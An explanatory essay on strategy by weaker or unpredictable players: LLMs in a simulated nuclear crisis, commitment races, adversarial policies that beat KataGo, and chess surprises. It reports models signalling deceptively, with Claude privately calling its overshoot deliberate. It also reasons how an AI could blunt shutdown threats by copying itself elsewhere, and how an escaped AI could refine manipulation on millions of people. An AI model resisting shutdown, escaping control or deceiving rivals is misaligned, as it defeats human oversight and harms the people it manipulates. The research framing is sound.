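Gemini came closest to playing the madman. It described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Its actions matched its signals only half the time, compared with over 70% for the other two, and opponents rated it "not credible" more than twice as often. It had the worst record of the three, winning four games and losing eight. Claude won eight and lost four. Claude's signals were reliable when little was at stake, but in nuclear exchanges it usually went further than it had announced.

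GPT-5.2 benefited most from surprise, after a long period of predictable restraint. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, because its opponents learnt they could escalate safely. When it faced defeat at a fixed deadline, it escalated sharply and won six games out of eight. Its opponents had often noticed the danger but still predicted restraint. In these games, breaking a settled pattern once worked much better than being unpredictable throughout.

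The models also misread one another's signals, as Soviet officials did with Nixon's. Claude often went further than it had signalled. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude described it as deliberate in its private reasoning.

The rules of the simulation explain some of these results. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Both sides lost forces in heavy fighting, but a game ended in shared ruin only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, which never happened. In a game of chicken, this would mean that both drivers could go straight and one would still win. So it is not very surprising that the players escalated and that threats didn't stop them.

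The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and told his opponent that he was erratic, so they prompted some of the talk about unpredictability. Every model played both roles, though, and only Gemini emphasised it so heavily. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Gemini may also have lost for reasons unrelated to its unpredictability. Comparing the strategies properly would require the same model to play many games with and without the madman act.

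### Threatening a more capable rival

None of this evidence involves a large gap in capability, so we can only reason about what would happen against a much better planner. Such a rival would presumably be better at telling a bluff from a real commitment. If Ann can tell exactly what Bob is going to do, he gains nothing by pretending to be mad. But if he really has thrown away the steering wheel, her insight helps him, because she will know he can't turn and will swerve.

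The more capable side can also commit first. An AI could hand a decision to a simple program that never yields, and show the code to its human rival. A rival who acts rationally would then have to yield.

It might also remove the other side's means of doing harm. If Ann drives a tank and would lose only half a point in a crash, the threshold of 1/*c* is 2. No probability is that high, so she will never swerve, however mad Bob is. Similarly, people can threaten to switch off an AI that runs in one building, but the threat loses most of its force once the AI has copies and electricity elsewhere. A good planner would try to arrange this before the conflict began.

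Threats don't work on some opponents. Nobody can threaten a virus into stopping, because it doesn't predict what people will do. A capable agent can understand a threat but have a fixed policy of ignoring threats, which gives its rivals no reason to make them.

But an agent can be very good at working out the best response to each situation and still have no such policy. Suppose a company faces a baseless lawsuit that would cost £20,000 to fight, and the claimant offers to drop it for £5,000. A company that looks at each case separately will pay, because settling is cheaper. Once others hear about the payment, a hundred more people sue. The claimants profit from the company's habit of always choosing the cheaper option, even if its lawyers are far cleverer than any of them.

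A rule that includes a little randomness can remove this gain. Suppose Ann makes it known that if Bob throws away his wheel, she will still go straight one time in ten. He then gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1 on average, which is worse than the 0 he would get if both swerved. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested a similar rule for dividing money with someone who makes unfair demands. If Bob commits anyway, Ann's rule makes her lose 1.9 on average instead of 1. The rule also works only on someone who responds to incentives, so it won't stop Bob if he really is too drunk to understand it.

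### The race to commit first

If committing first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can lead to disaster, and that building advanced AI systems that can modify themselves may be such a situation. The problem arises for agents that choose purely by expected consequences. As Kokotajlo defines them, such agents don't care whether someone's earlier malice created the choice they face, so they yield to a bully if yielding is now the better option.

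Two sides can race to commit first without either making a move. Suppose two AI systems are about to negotiate, and each can predict the other fairly well by thinking about it. If the first works out that the second has already committed to a hard bargain, its best reply is to accept, though it would have done better to commit before finding out. The second can reason the same way, so each has an incentive to commit early, before it has thought much about the other or about what demand would be sensible. If both commit to taking at least 70% of a joint profit, there is no deal and both get nothing.

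When each side is trying to make the other yield, thinking further can be a disadvantage. A crude program that always demands 70% will get it from a brilliant negotiator that accepts any offer better than nothing. This is probably the clearest way for a less capable agent to get its way without resources or luck. But it works only if the negotiator has no policy of refusing such demands, and two programs that both demand 70% will both get nothing.

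People who have studied the problem disagree about how serious it is. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way out, while Kokotajlo is less sure that a good solution exists. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that a superintelligence should avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still claims that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

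A compulsory delay might also help. Each side would announce its commitment, see what the others had announced, and only then decide whether to make it binding. This could start a new race over the final decision, and somebody would have to enforce the delay. All of this is still theory, because nobody has observed capable AI systems in such a race.

A government that needs weeks to pass a law would have little chance of committing faster than a computer program. People can do better by committing long before they meet the rival. Many shops, for example, have a safe with a time lock and a sign saying that the staff can't open it. A robber may be cleverer than the cashier and may frighten her, but he can't make her open the safe. He has a reason not to try once he reads the sign, and she doesn't need to seem irrational.

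## Strange moves that beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the training of a Go program that loses to amateurs but can beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 97 games out of 100. The program wins by playing strange moves that lead KataGo into blunders a human would avoid. It can't threaten KataGo, and unlike an amateur who receives piece odds in chess, it gets no head start.

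In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games, nearly all against itself. Like Leela Chess Zero, it combines a neural network with a search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional. They put KataGo's rating at about 4,500 when it examines about 500 positions per move. The best human at the time was rated 3,845 and, by the Elo formula, would win about one game in 44 against it.

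A Go program that trains by playing against itself only faces opponents that overlook the same things it does. There was still some reason to expect KataGo to be hard to trick, because those opponents take advantage of its mistakes, so it should learn to avoid any that are easy to exploit. In theory, an idealised form of this training leads to a strategy with the minimax guarantee, which no opponent can exploit.

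### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, which is a way of playing designed to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well. The adversary played against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from the games. It learned only from its own turns, so that it wouldn't pick up KataGo's style. The researchers could see which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but the adversary had no access to the network's internal settings.

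The adversary used this access in its search to predict replies with KataGo's network, whereas a self-trained program normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own. It could therefore set traps that KataGo was likely to fall into, even if any competent player would avoid them, much as Leela does against humans at piece odds.

The adversary started with random settings, so it would have lost every game against the strongest version of KataGo and learned very little. The researchers therefore matched it first against an early, weak version. Once it won more than half of its games, they gave it a stronger version, and later they raised the requirement to three quarters. In the last of 28 such steps, its opponent was the strongest network, searching 131,072 positions per move.

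The first attack the researchers found won almost on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and the adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human players would have agreed that some of the adversary's stones were as good as captured and given KataGo the win. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. When they stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

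Training a new adversary against the repaired KataGo produced a much more serious attack. It also worked against the original KataGo, with these results:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true figure in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More searching helps KataGo, but it is impractical as a defence because examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware.

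Training the adversary took about a million games and just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. A version trained with about half that computing won 94% of its games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

These results set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. A perfect player who took Black and White equally often would win at least half of its games against anyone. If KataGo wins only about 3% of its games against this adversary, the opponent best prepared to beat it would win at least about 97%, which is 47 percentage points more than anyone could win against a perfect player. The largest possible gap is 50 points, so a program can be far better than every human and still be almost as exploitable as possible.

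### A ring that KataGo doesn't defend

In this attack, the adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones eventually form a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones in several ways, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo's network badly misjudges such rings. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes games in which KataGo still rated its chances highly for many moves after its position had become hopeless. A search that starts from these estimates is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the ring.

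Amateurs can beat the adversary because they defend the ring, and its other moves are poor. The results therefore form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This circle includes a player well above human level, although other researchers had argued that such circles become rarer as players of games like Go get stronger. The Elo formula can't describe the circle because it gives each player only one rating.

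People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying records of the adversary's games and could then use it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program that the team didn't run. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would make a human professional practically certain to beat any opponent. KataGo therefore lost despite having both greater skill and greater resources. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one contributor mentions a player ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary amateur level, who also reported using the trick successfully.

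Pelrine adapted the attack to other programs better than the adversary did. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Pelrine understood the idea of the ring, so he didn't need to know each program's exact replies. He beat Leela Zero even when it searched 100,000 positions per move, and other people have beaten several more programs the same way.

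### Three attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions with such rings. These games made up only 0.08% of its games against itself, but they were enough to stop the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved versions. It won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing rings.

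*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was training on known attacks, which KataGo was already receiving. By the end of 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training as the May version had.

In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries as long as it searched at least 16 positions per move. But a separate adversary trained against the final KataGo also learned to capture rings.

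The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top humans when it searched about 33,000 positions per move, but it was no less vulnerable to rings. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against such a network, won 2.5% of games when the new program searched 512 positions per move.

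The table lists the main attacks that Tseng and colleagues trained against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's article about the same research.

| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks (December 2023 network) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known attacks (December 2023 network) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
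| Known attacks (December 2023 network) | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known attacks (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | New ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | New ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, predicting that it would capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even received a list of the moves the rule forbade.

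The defences gave some protection. The separate adversary that won 81% of games after the arms race won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, and training the adversary longer hardly helped. Within the arms race, finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computing in total as learning to stop them. But each repair stopped the particular attacks that KataGo had seen, and a slightly different ring, which would give a human no extra trouble, was often enough to beat it again.

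Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training a program against itself. A program whose only opponent never attacks rings gets no practice defending one. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while someone tries to beat it.

These figures describe networks from 2024 and earlier. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, repeats that none of the three defences withstood an attacker that could adapt. KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, which its developers say are generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. There seems to be no published test of a 2025 or 2026 network against a newly trained adversary, so the current version may be harder to beat than the networks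 in the table. The earlier failures are still a good reason not to assume that anyone has solved the problem.

People can also beat recent versions by ordinary means if they have a head start. In 2026, the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won a match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using rings or any similar trick. His result is evidence of how far ahead KataGo is in normal play, but not of how well it now defends against an attack designed to beat it.

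### What the weaker player needed

The adversary's moves were strange, but they served its goal against this opponent, so they were neither random nor irrational. The same moves would be irrational against an amateur, who would save the ring. Wang and colleagues also tried several odd strategies that they wrote by hand. One won almost half of its games as White against the original KataGo, but none did well once KataGo could no longer pass too early. A player who chose moves at random would be even less likely to build a ring, surround it and capture it in the right order.

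The adversary needed a great many attempts, with no penalty for losing, to find a strategy that worked. Suppose one odd strategy in 10,000 beats a certain opponent, and nobody can tell in advance which. Someone who picks one strategy for a single game that matters has a 0.01% chance of picking one that works. Someone who can test 50,000 in private has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰). The adversary searched more efficiently than this because it could improve a little after each game, even a loss, but it still needed about a million games.

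The attack also depended on an opponent that didn't learn between games. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would be suspicious of the next one, but KataGo's network was frozen, so it lost hundreds of games to the same trick. After its developers trained it further, the old adversary stopped working and the researchers had to find another attack.

Access to the opponent mattered most during the search for a weakness. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo themselves and ask its network about any position. Once they had found the ring, Pelrine could use it against programs he had no special access to. People have also used it against FineArt, Tencent's private program. A weaker side may therefore be able to practise on a similar opponent instead of an exact copy, if the two share the same weakness.

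It is also debatable whether the weaker side won. The adversary was a much worse Go player than KataGo, but KataGo was also up against the team of researchers who chose the target, designed the training, supplied the computers and noticed when the first attack was only a trick that relied on passing. KataGo can't study its rivals or work out why it keeps losing. Across most tasks, the team was the more capable side. The result shows that a system can be outstanding at a task and still be exploited at it. It is weaker evidence that a rival with greater general ability could be exploited, since such a rival might notice the attack and change its play.

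Researchers have found similar weaknesses outside Go, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit. In 2020, Gleave and others trained adversaries against programs that controlled simulated human figures, and some won by falling over or flailing about instead of blocking their opponent. The losing programs were worse than humans at these games, so their failures were less surprising than KataGo's. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes an automatic search for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays video-game football. The search makes small changes to the starting positions and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with other programs. The weaknesses it found included mistakes involving the offside rule.

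Developers can use the same methods to find weaknesses in a powerful AI system before they release it. They have a copy, they can run it as often as they like, and they can stop it from learning between tests. Those advantages would mostly disappear if the system escaped and kept changing. An AI looking for weaknesses in people couldn't restore somebody to how they were before the last attempt, but it could try different messages on a million people and reuse whatever worked, which is roughly how email scams develop.

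### Surprise moves by chess grandmasters

Top chess players also play moves that look worse than the alternatives, though much less extreme ones. Crónica's *La IA en el Ajedrez (2)* (2026), a column in a Mexican newspaper, reports that computer analysis has made many games between grandmasters end in draws. Some players therefore choose imperfect moves to complicate the game and confuse their opponents. They also hide the openings they have studied most and prepare traps at home.

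The column analyses a 2021 game between Najer and Fabiano Caruana, in which both players followed the computer's recommendations for about 21 moves. Caruana then made several inaccurate moves. Najer reached a winning position but lost the advantage on move 36 by recapturing with a pawn instead of his bishop, and the game ended in a draw. The column shows what a player might gain by taking an opponent out of familiar positions early, though it doesn't present the game as an example of a deliberate surprise.

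Whether a surprise move is worth trying depends on how likely the opponent is to find the best reply. Suppose White's usual move has an expected score of 55%, while a surprise gives 50% if Black finds the best reply and 65% if Black doesn't. If Black finds it with probability *q*, the surprise has an expected score of 65 − 15*q* per cent, which is more than 55% when *q* is below two thirds. For a human at the board who has never seen the move, *q* might be 40%, which gives White 59%. A strong engine would nearly always find the reply and hold White to about 50%.

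White can use an engine before the game to check that the surprise doesn't give away too much, so it may involve more calculation than the usual move. As with the attack on KataGo, the preparation happens in private, where mistakes have no consequences. Unlike the program in that attack, a grandmaster's rivals learn from published games. Once the surprise has appeared in one important game, they can find the best reply with their own engines, and White is usually better off returning to the ordinary move.
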